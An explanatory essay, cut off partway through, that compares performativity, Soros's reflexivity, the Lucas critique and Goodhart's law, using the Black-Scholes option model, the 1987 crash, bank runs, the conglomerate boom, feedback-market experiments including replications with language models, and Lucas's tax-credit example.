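# Performativity, Soros's Reflexivity, the Lucas Critique and Goodhart's Law Compared

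## How a description can change what it describes

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described how a rumour can ruin a healthy bank. A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps only a little as cash. If enough depositors believe the bank is about to fail, they all ask for their money at once. The bank runs out of cash, has to sell its loans and securities at whatever price it can get, and fails. The belief was false at first, but the withdrawals made it true. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the opposite case, a self-defeating prophecy, people's reactions make a true forecast false.

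Four ideas about this kind of feedback now have names. *Performativity* is the effect that stating or using a theory, model or forecast has on the thing it describes. *Reflexivity*, in the financier George Soros's sense, is a two-way loop between the fallible beliefs of people in a market and the market itself. The *Lucas critique*, after the economist Robert Lucas, is the argument that relations estimated under one policy cannot be trusted to predict the effects of another. *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The four are easy to confuse because in each, somebody describes a piece of social life, people react, and the description then fits better or worse. The terms themselves can also be ambiguous. *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* (Ortmann, 2026) lists six things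 that scholars have meant by "performativity of science", one of them close to acting on a stage.

### From a bet to a market

The word "performative" comes from J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher whose *How to Do Things with Words* came out in 1962. Austin pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of reporting something. In the right circumstances, a person who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet by saying it. The sentence is neither true nor false, but it can misfire, as "I do" does at a wedding if the groom is already married.

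Austin then rejected this distinction, because someone who says "the door is open" is also doing something; they might be informing or reminding a listener. He replaced the two classes of sentence with several kinds of act that a speaker can perform with a single sentence. Two of these are the illocutionary and the perlocutionary act. An illocutionary act is one the speaker performs *in* saying something, such as betting, promising or threatening, and it counts as that act because of a convention. A perlocutionary act is an effect the speaker brings about *by* saying something, such as alarming the person who hears the threat, and it depends on how the listener reacts.

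In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon extended the idea to economics, which he argued "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, the sociologist MacKenzie (2006) made this sweeping claim testable by distinguishing several strengths of performativity. Generic performativity requires only that people in the economy, such as traders or regulators, use some piece of economics. Effective performativity requires that their use of it also affects what happens. It includes Barnesian performativity, which MacKenzie named after the sociologist Barry Barnes and in which using a model makes economic life more like the model, and the opposite effect, counterperformativity.

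Each step is harder to establish than the one before. It is easy to check whether traders use a formula. Showing that the formula mattered requires knowing what would have happened without it. MacKenzie, for example, cites a suggestion that game theory, famous for its part in the American auctions of radio spectrum, was a gloss on a process that would have ended the same way without it. Establishing the strongest kinds of performativity also requires measuring how well the model fitted before and after it came into use.

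MacKenzie distinguished Barnesian performativity from Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, which it resembles, partly because "prophecy" suggests that the process involves only people's beliefs. A trading firm can build a model into its software and procedures, and the model then has effects even if the staff doubt it or have never heard of it. Merton's term also suggests that the original belief was false or arbitrary, and MacKenzie did not want to say that about the theory he was studying.

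### The option-pricing model

That theory concerns options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike price) up to a fixed date; a put option gives the right to sell. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, and Robert C. Merton supplied the now-standard derivation. This Merton is the sociologist's son, as MacKenzie points out in a column on Today in the Markets.

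The formula is based on the argument that a trader can reproduce the option's payoff exactly by holding a mixture of shares and borrowed money and adjusting it as the share price moves. The option and the mixture should therefore have the same price, since otherwise someone could buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference. This holds exactly only if trading is continuous and free, and share prices follow a random walk in which very large jumps almost never happen. Traders in 1973 paid commissions, so the model did not describe their market.

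Most of what goes into the formula is easy to observe. The exception is volatility, the size of the share's price swings expressed as a yearly percentage. For an option whose strike price equals the current share price S, with volatility σ and T years to run, a good approximation (leaving out interest) is

C ≈ 0.4 × S × σ × √T

One can also run the formula backwards to find the volatility that would justify an option's market price. This is the *implied volatility*.

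The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, and traders there used the model in several ways. Black sold them paper sheets of theoretical prices, which they carried into the trading pits. Traders began to compare options by implied volatility, and soon talked of buying and selling volatility rather than options. The exchange's former counsel credited the model with ending the old complaint that options were gambling. So the model was generically performative, and it would be odd to deny that it was also effective. The dispute is over whether using the model made prices fit it.

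On the exchange's first day, Mathew Gladstein, one of the first traders to work from the model, found call options selling for 30 to 40 per cent more than the model implied. He rang Scholes and told him, "Your model is a joke." Scholes and Merton checked their work and stood by it, and Gladstein asked his firm for more money so he could sell the overpriced options. Option prices then fell towards the model's values.

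The model did not necessarily pull them down. Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, compared option quotations from New York in 1873–75 with modern ones and estimated the implied volatility of a one-month option on a share whose actual volatility was 30 per cent. The last column below shows the result of applying the approximation above to those estimates, for a $100 share.

| | Volatility | Option price |
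|---|---|---|
| The model, given the share's actual volatility | 30% | $3.45 |
| Market in the 1870s | 54% | $6.20 |
| Modern exchange | 36% | $4.15 |

Buyers in the 1870s thus paid about 80 per cent more than the model's price, and modern buyers pay about 20 per cent more. But Mixon finds that the gap narrowed as soon as the exchange opened, and credits the exchange. Before 1973 brokers had sold options one at a time, on terms that made prices hard to compare. The exchange standardised the contracts and let professionals compete to sell them, which would push down inflated prices whether or not anyone used the formula. Gladstein's experience is compatible with this, because prices may have dropped a long way at once and still left a gap for traders with the model to close. The exchange seems to me at least as good an explanation as the model for the general *level* of option prices.

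The case for performativity is stronger for the *pattern* of prices. In the model, volatility is a property of the share, so all options on the same share should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike price. The economist Mark Rubinstein tested this on trades from 1976 to 1978, and the model broadly passed. But Black had been telling subscribers to look for two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, then buy the one with the lower volatility and sell the other. Traders who followed this advice pushed the two volatilities closer together, which helped the model pass the test.

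The data are rougher than this suggests. MacKenzie reports a case from Rubinstein's records in which a single option on Polaroid shares traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price did not move. Mixon notes that Rubinstein also found a slope in implied volatility that changed direction over time, so the line was never perfectly flat.

In the crash of 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 share index lost about 20 per cent and futures contracts on it lost 29 per cent. Under the model's random walk, the fall in futures had a probability of about 1 in 10^160. The model itself may have helped cause the crash. Large investors had been paying for "portfolio insurance", which used the model's recipe to imitate a put option without buying one. This requires selling more shares, or futures on them, as the price falls. One investor can do this without trouble, but when many do it, their selling lowers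 the price and they all have to sell again. Hayne Leland, the economist who had thought of the scheme, recalled his firm's trader saying that if he made all the sales it called for, prices would go to zero.

This is MacKenzie's main example of counterperformativity, though nobody has settled how much of the fall the insurers caused. Option prices changed after the fall. The flat line gave way to a "skew", in which implied volatility varies with the strike price, and the flat line has not returned. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, calls the model's performativity "incomplete and historically specific".

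People who understand counterperformativity can also use it on purpose. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between the buyers and sellers of all exchange-traded options in the United States and demands deposits from them against losses. If its risk model assumes that large price moves are nearly impossible, one such move sharply raises its estimate of risk, and the corporation has to demand huge extra deposits during a panic. During fieldwork in Chicago in 1999–2000, MacKenzie found that the corporation had switched to a model in which extreme moves are fairly common, in order to make market catastrophes less likely. The new model's estimates hardly change after a shock, so the corporation does not have to make these sudden demands.

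MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argued in *Constructing a market, performing theory* that option theory succeeded because markets changed to suit it, not because it had discovered existing patterns. One objection is that the formula was close to correct, and traders learned this by losing money whenever they ignored it. MacKenzie concedes much of this. He writes that if Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that doubled every price, it could not have lasted, because buyers would have lost steadily and other traders would have exploited the error. So using the model could make it true only because its prices were near those that arbitrage would support anyway.

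Brisset goes further in *On Performativity* (2017), arguing that the model never became self-fulfilling and that the crash proves the financial world never fitted the theory. I think this confuses share prices with option prices. The crash is strong evidence against the model's assumption about how share prices move, but option prices could still have matched the formula for a decade while that assumption was wrong. Mixon found that a skew already existed in the 1870s, which he takes as a sign that modern theory did not create the basic habits of option pricing. But if option markets usually show a skew, then the nearly flat years before 1987 are the exception that needs explaining, and traders' use of Black's sheets is a plausible explanation.

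### Is "performative" the right word?

Some philosophers think that none of this deserves Austin's term. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, argues that saying "I promise" is itself the promise, not a cause of it. Publishing a pricing formula changes a market only through ordinary causation, because people have to read the formula, learn it, calculate with it and put money behind it. If that counts as performing, he says, then physics performs bridges. He adds that a promise to pay 100 euros is a complete promise to pay exactly that, whereas Barnesian performativity requires only that the world become *more* like the model. Mäki grants that markets are full of real performatives, such as a trader's "done" at the close of a deal, but he objects that using the same word for these and for causal effects makes them harder to tell apart.

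Ortmann replies that Mäki has rescued only half of Austin. The words-make-it-so quality belongs to illocutionary acts, and Austin ended by treating these as one of several ways of doing things with words. Effects on listeners are another, and changes in a market can count as distant effects of that sort. Ortmann proposes to sort statements by how far they alter the thing they refer to. Astronomers who reclassify Pluto do nothing to Pluto. An economist who announces that a bank is unstable may make it so. "I resign" brings about the very resignation it refers to. (Ortmann calls the middle class "reflexive", which has nothing to do with Soros.)

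Ortmann seems right about Austin, but Mäki's distinction is still useful in practice. Unlike a resignation, a change that works through other people's reactions can fall short of what was described or go beyond it, and the option model's effects arguably did both.

Ortmann also questions something more basic than the choice of word, namely whether the option model was ever about a real market. The model can be read as a conditional, which says that given this volatility and these assumptions, a certain price is the rational one. Nothing traders do could make that more or less true, so on this reading their use of the model had effects but never changed its accuracy. The model can also be read as a description of the prices in Chicago, in which case its accuracy could change. Black and Scholes seem to have moved between the two readings in their 1973 paper. Ortmann accepts that one model can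 serve as both over its lifetime, so before asking whether a description became more accurate, one has to specify what it described.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

With a numerical forecast that is easier. Call the published forecast f and the outcome that follows it y. The *response function* is the rule

y = R(f)

that gives the outcome for each forecast one might publish. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it was about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of machine-learning models that change their own data, retell the answer that came in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, showed that a forecast can allow for its own effect.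 What the forecaster needs is a *fixed point*, a forecast for which f = R(f).

To prove that at least one forecast comes true, suppose that forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and that the outcome R(f) is a continuous function of the forecast f, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The difference R(f) − f cannot be negative at f = 0, because no outcome is below 0, and it cannot be positive at f = 1, because no outcome is above 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true.

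If people's response to a forecast is not continuous, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if everyone stays away from a beach whenever the forecast says it will be at least half full, and everyone goes otherwise, no forecast can be right.

For a worked example, take a navigation service that forecasts how full a road will be at rush hour, as a share of its capacity. With no forecast, drivers fill 0.8 of it. Once the service publishes one, suppose that

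y = 0.9 − 0.5f

so that every ten points on the forecast send five points of traffic elsewhere. A forecast of 0.8 that the service kept to itself would be exactly right. If it publishes 0.8, the outcome is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the forecast is wrong by 0.3. To find the fixed point, set y equal to f. Then f = 0.9 − 0.5f, so 1.5f = 0.9 and f = 0.6.

Publishing 0.8 was counterperformative because it made a correct forecast wrong. Publishing 0.6 is Barnesian, since the forecast would have been off by 0.2 if the service had kept it private, and publication makes it exact. The drivers and the response function are the same in both cases, so whether a forecast undermines itself can depend on which number the forecaster picks as well as on how people react to forecasts.

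The 1954 result does not show that a forecaster can find the fixed point. The proof takes R as given, but a forecaster learns about R one point at a time, by publishing a forecast and observing the outcome. Suppose the service publishes yesterday's outcome as today's forecast. Starting from 0.8, it gets 0.5, then 0.65, then 0.575, and approaches 0.6, with the error halving each day because the slope is −0.5. Now let drivers react more strongly, so that y = 1.32 − 1.2f. The fixed point is still 0.6, but a service that starts at 0.7 gets 0.48, then 0.744, then about 0.43, and moves further away each day. For a straight line, this method works only if the slope is between −1 and 1.

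The result also does not show that the fixed point is a good outcome. In the bank example, let f be the forecast share of depositors who will withdraw, and suppose that the share who actually withdraw is R(f) = 3f² − 2f³. Small scares then fade and large ones grow, and the fixed points are 0, ½ and 1. An economist who announces that nobody will withdraw and one who announces that everybody will are equally accurate, even though only the second announcement destroys the bank.

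### Four questions to ask of any case

1. What sets off the change? Depositors only have to hear a rumour and believe it. The option model had its effects through use, sometimes by people who had no opinion of it.
2. What changes? It might be a bank's solvency, the price of options, or, as perhaps in 1987, the behaviour of the shares underneath them.
3. Does the description become more accurate or less? The comparison is with how well it would have fitted had nobody published or used it, and the answer can differ for different parts of one model.
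4. What would repair the error? The navigation service can publish 0.6 instead of 0.8. A better estimate of volatility would not have rescued the portfolio insurers, because their trouble was that too many of them were following the same recipe.

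## Soros's reflexivity in markets

George Soros's theory is about booms and crashes that arise when people act on mistaken views, even if no one follows a formula as the portfolio insurers of 1987 did. As a student at the London School of Economics in the 1950s, Soros read the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a test can refute a scientific law but no number of tests can prove one. Popper's emphasis on how little people know for certain conflicted with the economic theory of the time, which assumed perfect knowledge. After starting a career in financial markets, Soros set out an alternative in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) and restated it in a 2013 essay, *Fallibility, Reflexivity and the Human Uncertainty Principle*.

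### Two premises and a circle

In that essay Soros starts from two premises. The first, fallibility, is that people who take part in a situation never understand it perfectly. They can know particular facts, but their overall view is biased, inconsistent, or both. The second, reflexivity, is that people act on these flawed views and so change the situation.

In Soros's account, thinking has two functions. The cognitive function is to understand the world, with causation running from the world to the mind. The manipulative function is to change the world to one's advantage, with causation running the other way. Someone who says "it is raining" is using only the cognitive function, since the remark has no effect on the weather and anyone can check it. Saying "I love you", however, may change how the other person behaves, which may change how the speaker feels, and so whether the statement is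 still true.

In symbols (not Soros's own), the two functions are

belief = C(situation)

situation = M(belief)

In Soros's account, people try to understand a situation (the cognitive function) and also act to change it (the manipulative function). The cognitive function needs a situation that exists independently of what people believe about it, and the manipulative function needs a belief that is already settled. When both operate at once, each takes its input from the other's output, so neither has an independent variable. For example, an investor trying to work out what a company is worth is partly looking at the effects of investors' earlier beliefs.

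Soros's case depends on fallibility, because the circle alone does not make the outcome uncertain. Two equations in two unknowns often have a solution, and the fixed-point result of 1954 shows that a forecast can allow for its own effect. In Soros's account, beliefs and events influence each other without determining each other, so C and M are not fixed rules that somebody could write down and solve. People also change how they interpret events as they go along. The result is what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, as opposed to risk, because nobody knows the probabilities.

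### Credit and collateral

In Soros's account, every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. In a property boom, the simplest case, the trend is that credit becomes cheaper and easier to get. The misconception is that the value of the collateral (the property a lender can seize if the borrower stops paying) does not depend on how much banks lend.

A buyer borrows $160,000 to purchase a $200,000 house. Easier credit then brings in more buyers, and the price rises to $250,000. If the borrower now loses their job, they can sell the house and repay the loan in full, so the bank records no loss. Across thousands of loans, defaults fall. Banks conclude that lending on houses is safer than they thought and relax their standards, which brings in still more buyers. The low default rate seems to justify easier lending, but easier lending helped produce that low rate by raising house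 prices.

If the price instead falls to $150,000, the same borrower cannot repay the loan by selling the house. Banks seize houses and sell them, which lowers prices and puts more borrowers in the same position. Lending peaks just before this happens, so a great deal of debt is outstanding when prices fall. Soros therefore expects slow booms and steep busts.

In Soros's account, a boom goes through stages. At first few people notice the trend. Once they do, their expectations speed it up. A setback may then end the boom early, but a boom that survives comes out stronger because people take its survival as evidence that they were right. Eventually expectations run so far ahead of reality that many people see the mistake, but they carry on for a while in what Soros calls a twilight period. Then the trend reverses, and the decline reinforces itself.

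The loop can work without collateral. In the 1970s, banks judged countries such as Brazil by ratios like debt to national income. Heavy lending improved these ratios, which encouraged more lending, until the United States raised interest rates in 1980 and the bubble burst in 1982.

### How an overpriced share can raise earnings

Reflexivity also works through channels other than debt. In *Financial Markets*, the transcript of a 2009 lecture, Soros (2012) returns to the example that first illustrated the theory, the conglomerate boom of the late 1960s. Conglomerates grew by buying other companies, often with their own shares.

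Suppose a conglomerate has a million shares and earns $1 million a year, or $1 per share. Investors pay 10 times yearly earnings for ordinary companies but 30 times for this one because they expect it to grow, so each share costs $30. The conglomerate issues 333,333 new shares, worth $10 million, to buy an ordinary company that also earns $1 million a year. It then earns $2 million on 1,333,333 shares, or $1.50 per share. Earnings per share have grown by 50 per cent, although neither business has improved.

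Investors who see this growth may decide that 30 times earnings was the right price after all. The share then costs $45, and the next takeover is easier still. The growth is real, because at the ordinary 10 times earnings a share was worth $10 before the takeover and $15 after it. The inflated price has therefore raised the value it was supposed to reflect. The gain came from the owners of the other company, who accepted overpriced shares as payment.

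To grow by another 50 per cent, the conglomerate has to buy a company that earns $2 million, and then one that earns $4 million. Eventually it runs out of targets. If investors then pay only 10 times earnings, takeovers no longer raise earnings per share, and the reason for the high price disappears. Soros places the turning point at a conglomerate's failed attempt to take over a large bank. The president of another conglomerate, Ogden Corporation, told him, "I have no audience to play to."

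Soros thinks behavioural economics, which studies people's errors of judgement, covers only half of the reflexive process. It explains why investors misprice a share, but not how the wrong price then affects the company.

### An experiment with two kinds of feedback

In a real market it is hard to tell how much of a price comes from expectations. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues avoided this problem in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004) by building artificial markets at the University of Amsterdam. They divided 78 participants, mostly students, into 13 markets of six. In each of 50 periods the participants forecast the next price, and a computer calculated the actual price from their average forecast. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the pricing rule or anyone else's forecasts. Their only task was to forecast accurately,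 and the experimenters paid them for accuracy.

Six markets had negative feedback. They imitated a crop market, in which farmers who expect a high price grow more and so push the price down. The other seven had positive feedback and imitated a market for shares, in which investors who expect a high price buy and so push it up. With f as the average forecast and y as the price, the rules were

y = 60 − (20/21)(f − 60) (negative feedback)

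y = 60 + (20/21)(f − 60) (positive feedback)

plus a small random shock. These are response functions with the same single fixed point, 60, and they differ only in the sign of the slope.

If the average forecast is 30, the price under negative feedback is 60 + (20/21) × 30, or about 88.6, so the forecast is wrong by about 58.6. Under positive feedback, the same forecast leads to a price of 60 − (20/21) × 30, or about 31.4, so it is wrong by about 1.4. In general, when a group agrees on a forecast, its error is 41/21 of the forecast's distance from 60 under negative feedback and 1/21 of that distance under positive feedback.

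*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) restates the pay rule. A participant earned the fraction 1 − (error/7)² of the maximum, and nothing for an error of 7 or more. Without the random shock, a group in full agreement would have earned the following.

| Everyone forecasts | Price, negative feedback | Pay | Price, positive feedback | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
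| 30 | 88.6 | 0% | 31.4 | 95.8% |
| 50 | 69.5 | 0% | 50.5 | 99.5% |
| 60 | 60.0 | 100% | 60.0 | 100% |
| 90 | 31.4 | 0% | 88.6 | 95.8% |

Under negative feedback, participants could easily see that they were wrong, and prices mostly settled near 60 within ten periods. Under positive feedback, almost any shared forecast looked like a good one. Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, describes a group that agreed on a price of about 30 within two or three periods, although its members could not communicate. In most of the positive-feedback markets, the price then swung slowly around 60, and in two it seemed to stay above 60.

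The price was still pulled weakly towards 60. If everyone had forecast that the last price would repeat, the distance from 60 would have halved about every 14 periods. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that participants in these markets also extrapolated, adding on average about two thirds of the latest price change to their forecasts. This carried the price past 60. Extrapolating was sensible because it produced accurate forecasts and good pay, so a bubble does not require every buyer to be deluded. Soros says much the same about real bubbles: "When I see a bubble forming I rush in to buy."

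Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria*, uses the results to judge between Soros and the economist John Muth. Muth introduced rational expectations, the assumption that people's expectations match the true probabilities given what they know. He argued in 1961 that individual errors hardly matter in the aggregate unless they are strongly correlated. As he would have expected, errors in the negative-feedback markets did not keep the price away from 60 for long. In the positive-feedback markets, everyone was wrong in the same direction, and the price moved in that direction too.

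It is less clear how long such errors last. Heemeijer and colleagues thought their positive-feedback markets might all have reached 60 with more time. But Hommes reports a related experiment in which the price rose to more than 15 times the fundamental value (what the asset's dividends justified) and crashed only after it hit a ceiling set by the experimenters. In similar markets that also contained computer traders that always bet on a return to the fundamental value, prices stayed much closer to it.

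None of these experiments tests the share-price channel. The experimenters fixed the demand and supply rules in advance, so a price of 30 did not change the fundamental value of 60. In the conglomerate boom, by contrast, the share price changed what the company earned. If a price of 30 also damaged a company until it was worth only 30, even the weak pull back to 60 would disappear. The experiments therefore support Soros's claim that expectations and prices can sustain each other, but they leave open whether prices also change fundamentals, which is the part of his theory he thinks economists have neglected.

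### Reflexivity without a model

The word "reflexivity" is also used more broadly, in ways that make it almost a synonym for performativity. Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, uses it when theorising about something influences that thing. Hands, who introduced the journal symposium containing Soros's 2013 essay, describes observation of the economy leading to ideas that change behaviour and therefore the economy. Soros makes the two concepts easy to confuse by using an example that fits both his own sense of reflexivity and performativity. In that example, the belief that markets are efficient changes how investors behave and so changes markets.

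The conglomerate boom shows how reflexivity differs from performativity. Nobody had to publish a theory of conglomerates or build one into a trading system for the boom to happen. Investors did use a formal measure, earnings per share, but it was correct. Their mistake was to read takeovers as a sign of good management. There was no model, so the question of whether a model became more or less accurate does not apply.

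Performativity and reflexivity also differ in what changes. The Black–Scholes formula stayed the same while option prices moved towards the prices it gave and later away from them. In the conglomerate boom, investors' expectations and companies' earnings per share each pushed the other up. Correcting one published number, as the navigation service could, would not have stopped this feedback.

Soros also denies that markets normally reach equilibrium. Barnesian performativity can end in a stable match between a model and the world, but Soros considers such a match an extreme case and prefers to speak of "near-equilibrium" conditions even in calm periods. He says negative feedback is more common than positive and usually keeps errors within bounds, but rarely removes them altogether. When positive feedback prevails, as in a bubble, statistics from calm periods become a poor guide.

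### Is it obvious, and can anyone test it?

Soros accepts the complaint that all this is obvious, "but only up to a point". He replies that economists built their theories as if it were false. This is unfair to some of them, since Muth explicitly allowed for correlated errors and Keynes had compared investing to guessing which face other judges of a beauty contest would choose. Finance researchers have also paid some attention to the share-price channel. When Soros spoke at London Business School, a respondent identified as Shiva agreed with his examples and said they fitted a "catering theory", in which managers boost reported earnings, sometimes through takeovers, because investors respond strongly to earnings surprises.

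A more serious complaint is that the theory is too loose to test. If a boom can either survive a setback or end with it, and the exact turning point is, as Soros says, "inherently unpredictable", then almost any price history will fit the theory. In the 2009 lecture he admitted that neither his theory nor the efficient market hypothesis (the claim that prices reflect all available information) is strictly falsifiable by Popper's standards. He also admitted that in 1998 he had called the end of a decades-long credit "super-bubble" ten years too early.

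In *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, Beinhocker (2013) replies that a theory can make testable predictions without forecasting the future. Evolutionary theory cannot predict which species will appear next, but Darwin said that fossils should exist in rocks older than the Cambrian period, and researchers eventually found them. Beinhocker argues that Soros similarly predicts that bubbles go through particular phases.

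This is a fair defence of Soros's method but only a partial defence of his theory. He says that real bubbles rarely follow his pattern exactly, and that currencies show no contrast between slow booms and steep busts, so it is unclear what historical evidence would count against his theory. The individual mechanisms he describes are easier to test. His account of conglomerates would be wrong if overpriced companies did not buy others with their shares, or if doing so did not raise their earnings per share. Neither test would settle his dispute with the efficient market hypothesis. Shiva defended a modest version of the hypothesis, that nobody can make unusual profits from information already available. This could be true even if bubbles occur, provided nobody can tell when they will end.

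Bronk, in *Reflexivity unpacked* (2014), breaks the theory down into ideas that other researchers have already analysed well, including performativity, self-reinforcing feedback and uncertainty. He is largely right, and the theory is therefore less original than Soros makes it sound. The combination still matters, because self-reinforcing feedback alone does not explain why a rising share price should raise a company's earnings. The explanation is that the company can use its shares to pay for takeovers.

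Bronk also criticizes Soros for largely ignoring the shared stories and mental models that lead people in a market to make the same mistake. The Amsterdam results partly support this criticism. Participants who forecast in similar ways did move the price together, but they needed only a common habit of following trends, and had no shared story about the market beyond a short set of instructions.

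### Does the loop need people?

Soros originally used reflexivity to divide the social sciences from the natural sciences. He argued that planes did not change the laws of aerodynamics, whereas a theory of markets can change markets. Beinhocker objects that this line is in the wrong place. His description of a reflexive system does not mention people, only an agent that has a goal, perceives its surroundings, acts on them, and uses an internal model to connect what it perceives with what it does. A thermostat meets these conditions, but its rule never changes. Beinhocker therefore also requires that the agent revise its model in response to what happens, and that the system be complex enough to make learning difficult.

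By this definition, an evolving forest is reflexive, and a market of stock-trading robots may be too. Beinhocker also counts a single bacterium swimming towards sugar as reflexive, which seems to conflict with his requirement that many different agents interact.

In a postscript to the 2013 essay, Soros conceded Beinhocker's main point, that it was right to study a spectrum of systems instead of reserving reflexivity for the social sciences. He still wanted economists to treat the natural and social sciences as separate for now, to weaken the influence of rational choice theory, but thought the separation could do more harm than good in the long run.

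In the essay, Soros asks whether a chimpanzee, a dolphin or a computerised trading program is a "thinking participant", but does not really answer. He says only that humans have language, emotions and culture, and that their views of the world are richer than any other creature's. Beinhocker's test gives a more definite answer. A program that sells a fixed number of shares for each fall in the price, as portfolio insurance did, is closer to the thermostat. It can help to cause a crash, but it has no view of the market for the crash to change. A program that revises its forecasting rule in response to prices it helped to move would count as a participant.

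Language models are a harder case because they produce reasons as well as forecasts, and the two can conflict. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the Amsterdam experiment in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models now long out of date. Like the students, the models followed trends under positive feedback but not under negative feedback, though their forecasting rules varied less. In one market, GPT-3.5 produced a bubble. Only the numerical forecasts affected the price, and the bubble stopped growing when one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though its written reasoning still predicted a further rise.

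In the trading experiments of *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), however, language models usually kept prices near fundamental value and rarely produced the booms and busts that human traders do. A market of programs may therefore be more or less prone to bubbles than a market of people, depending on which programs are trading and how the market turns their forecasts into prices.

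## The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

In Soros's theory, problems start with what people believe about a market, whereas in Robert Lucas's they start when a government changes its policy. By the early 1970s, economists were using large statistical models to compare policies. They estimated a model's equations from past data, then entered a proposed tax or interest rate to predict its effects. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that such comparisons were invalid, however well the model fitted the data.

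### Lucas's argument

The Lucas critique has two premises. The first is that a model's equations summarise what people do, such as how much households spend and firms invest, and that people follow decision rules suited to their circumstances. The second is that the best decision rule depends on what people expect, including how they expect the government to behave. So if the government changes its behaviour, people's decision rules change, and so do the model's equations.

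In symbols, the models had the form

next year's economy = F(y, x, θ, ε)

where y is the state of the economy this year, x is the set of policy instruments such as tax rates, ε is random shocks, and θ is the parameters that economists estimate. The policy rule, the regular way in which the government sets x, has its own parameters, λ. Economists had assumed that θ would stay the same whatever λ was. Lucas replied that θ depends on λ, so they should write it as θ(λ).

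One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of output to be high and unemployment low when inflation is high. Imagine a baker who sees the price of bread rise but cannot tell whether people want more bread or all prices are going up. Only the first is a reason to bake more. The baker's best guess is that bread itself accounts for a share

w = V(bread) / (V(bread) + V(all))

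of any unexpected rise. Here V(bread) is the variance, a measure of fluctuation, of the price of bread relative to other prices, and V(all) is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two are equal, w is one half. Suppose also that sellers raise output by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent that they put down to their own product. Then for the whole economy

output gap = ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

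where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level.

While inflation averages 2 per cent and people expect 2 per cent, an economist who cannot observe expectations will find that the output gap equals ½ × inflation − 1. This equation correctly gives a gap of 1 per cent in a year of 4 per cent inflation. It also seems to imply that permanent inflation of 6 per cent would keep output 2 per cent above normal. But once people expect 6 per cent, the gap returns to zero and the correct equation becomes ½ × inflation − 3. If the new policy is also more erratic, so that V(all) triples, w falls to one quarter and the slope halves as well.

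The old equation described the economy it came from well, so a good forecasting record is no evidence that a model can compare policies. A forecast for next quarter usually concerns an economy with the same policy rule as before, but comparing policies requires the value of θ under a rule that may never have been in force. Lucas noted that forecasters re-estimated their equations often and adjusted an equation's constant when its recent errors all went the same way. This helps them keep up with a drifting θ but cannot show how far θ would move under an untried policy.

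Lucas did not claim to have discovered the problem. In *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) trace it to Ragnar Frisch, who complained in 1938 that the relations making up Jan Tinbergen's pioneering model might not hold if something else in the economy changed.

### A tax credit that works better when it is brief

An investment tax credit refunds part of what a firm spends on equipment. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how tax changes affect investment, implicitly assuming that firms expected each change to be permanent. But governments wanted to use the credit to fight recessions, which requires making it temporary so that firms buy equipment sooner.

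Lucas took the yearly cost of capital to be 14 per cent and depreciation to be 15 per cent. Suppose a machine costs $100 and the credit is 10 per cent. This example omits the tax on profits, which does not affect the ratios below. With no credit, owning the machine for a year costs $29, with $14 in interest and $15 in depreciation. A permanent credit cuts the price of a new machine to $90. It also cuts the resale value of a used one, because buyers can get the credit on a new machine instead. The yearly cost is then 29 per cent of $90, or $26.10, so the firm saves only $2.90.

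If the credit is available now but will certainly be gone next year, the firm pays $90, or $102.60 with interest, and a year later owns a machine worth $85, because new ones cost $100 again. The machine has cost it $17.60 for the year. If there is no credit now but one will certainly be available next year, the firm pays $114 with interest and a year later owns a machine worth $76.50, so the year's cost is $37.50. Firms therefore have a strong reason to wait for the credit.

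| How the credit behaves | Yearly cost without it | Yearly cost with it | Saving | Compared with permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected, then permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 | 1 |
| On and off in alternate years | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 | about 7 |
| On for one year, off for five on average | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 | about 4.5 |

The general formula for the saving per dollar of credit is

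1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)

where r is the cost of capital, d is depreciation, q is the chance that a credit now off will be on next year, and p is the chance that a credit now on will stay on. The three rows set (q, p) to (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1/5, 0). In Lucas's model the equipment that firms want increases in proportion to the saving, so the ratios also apply to investment.

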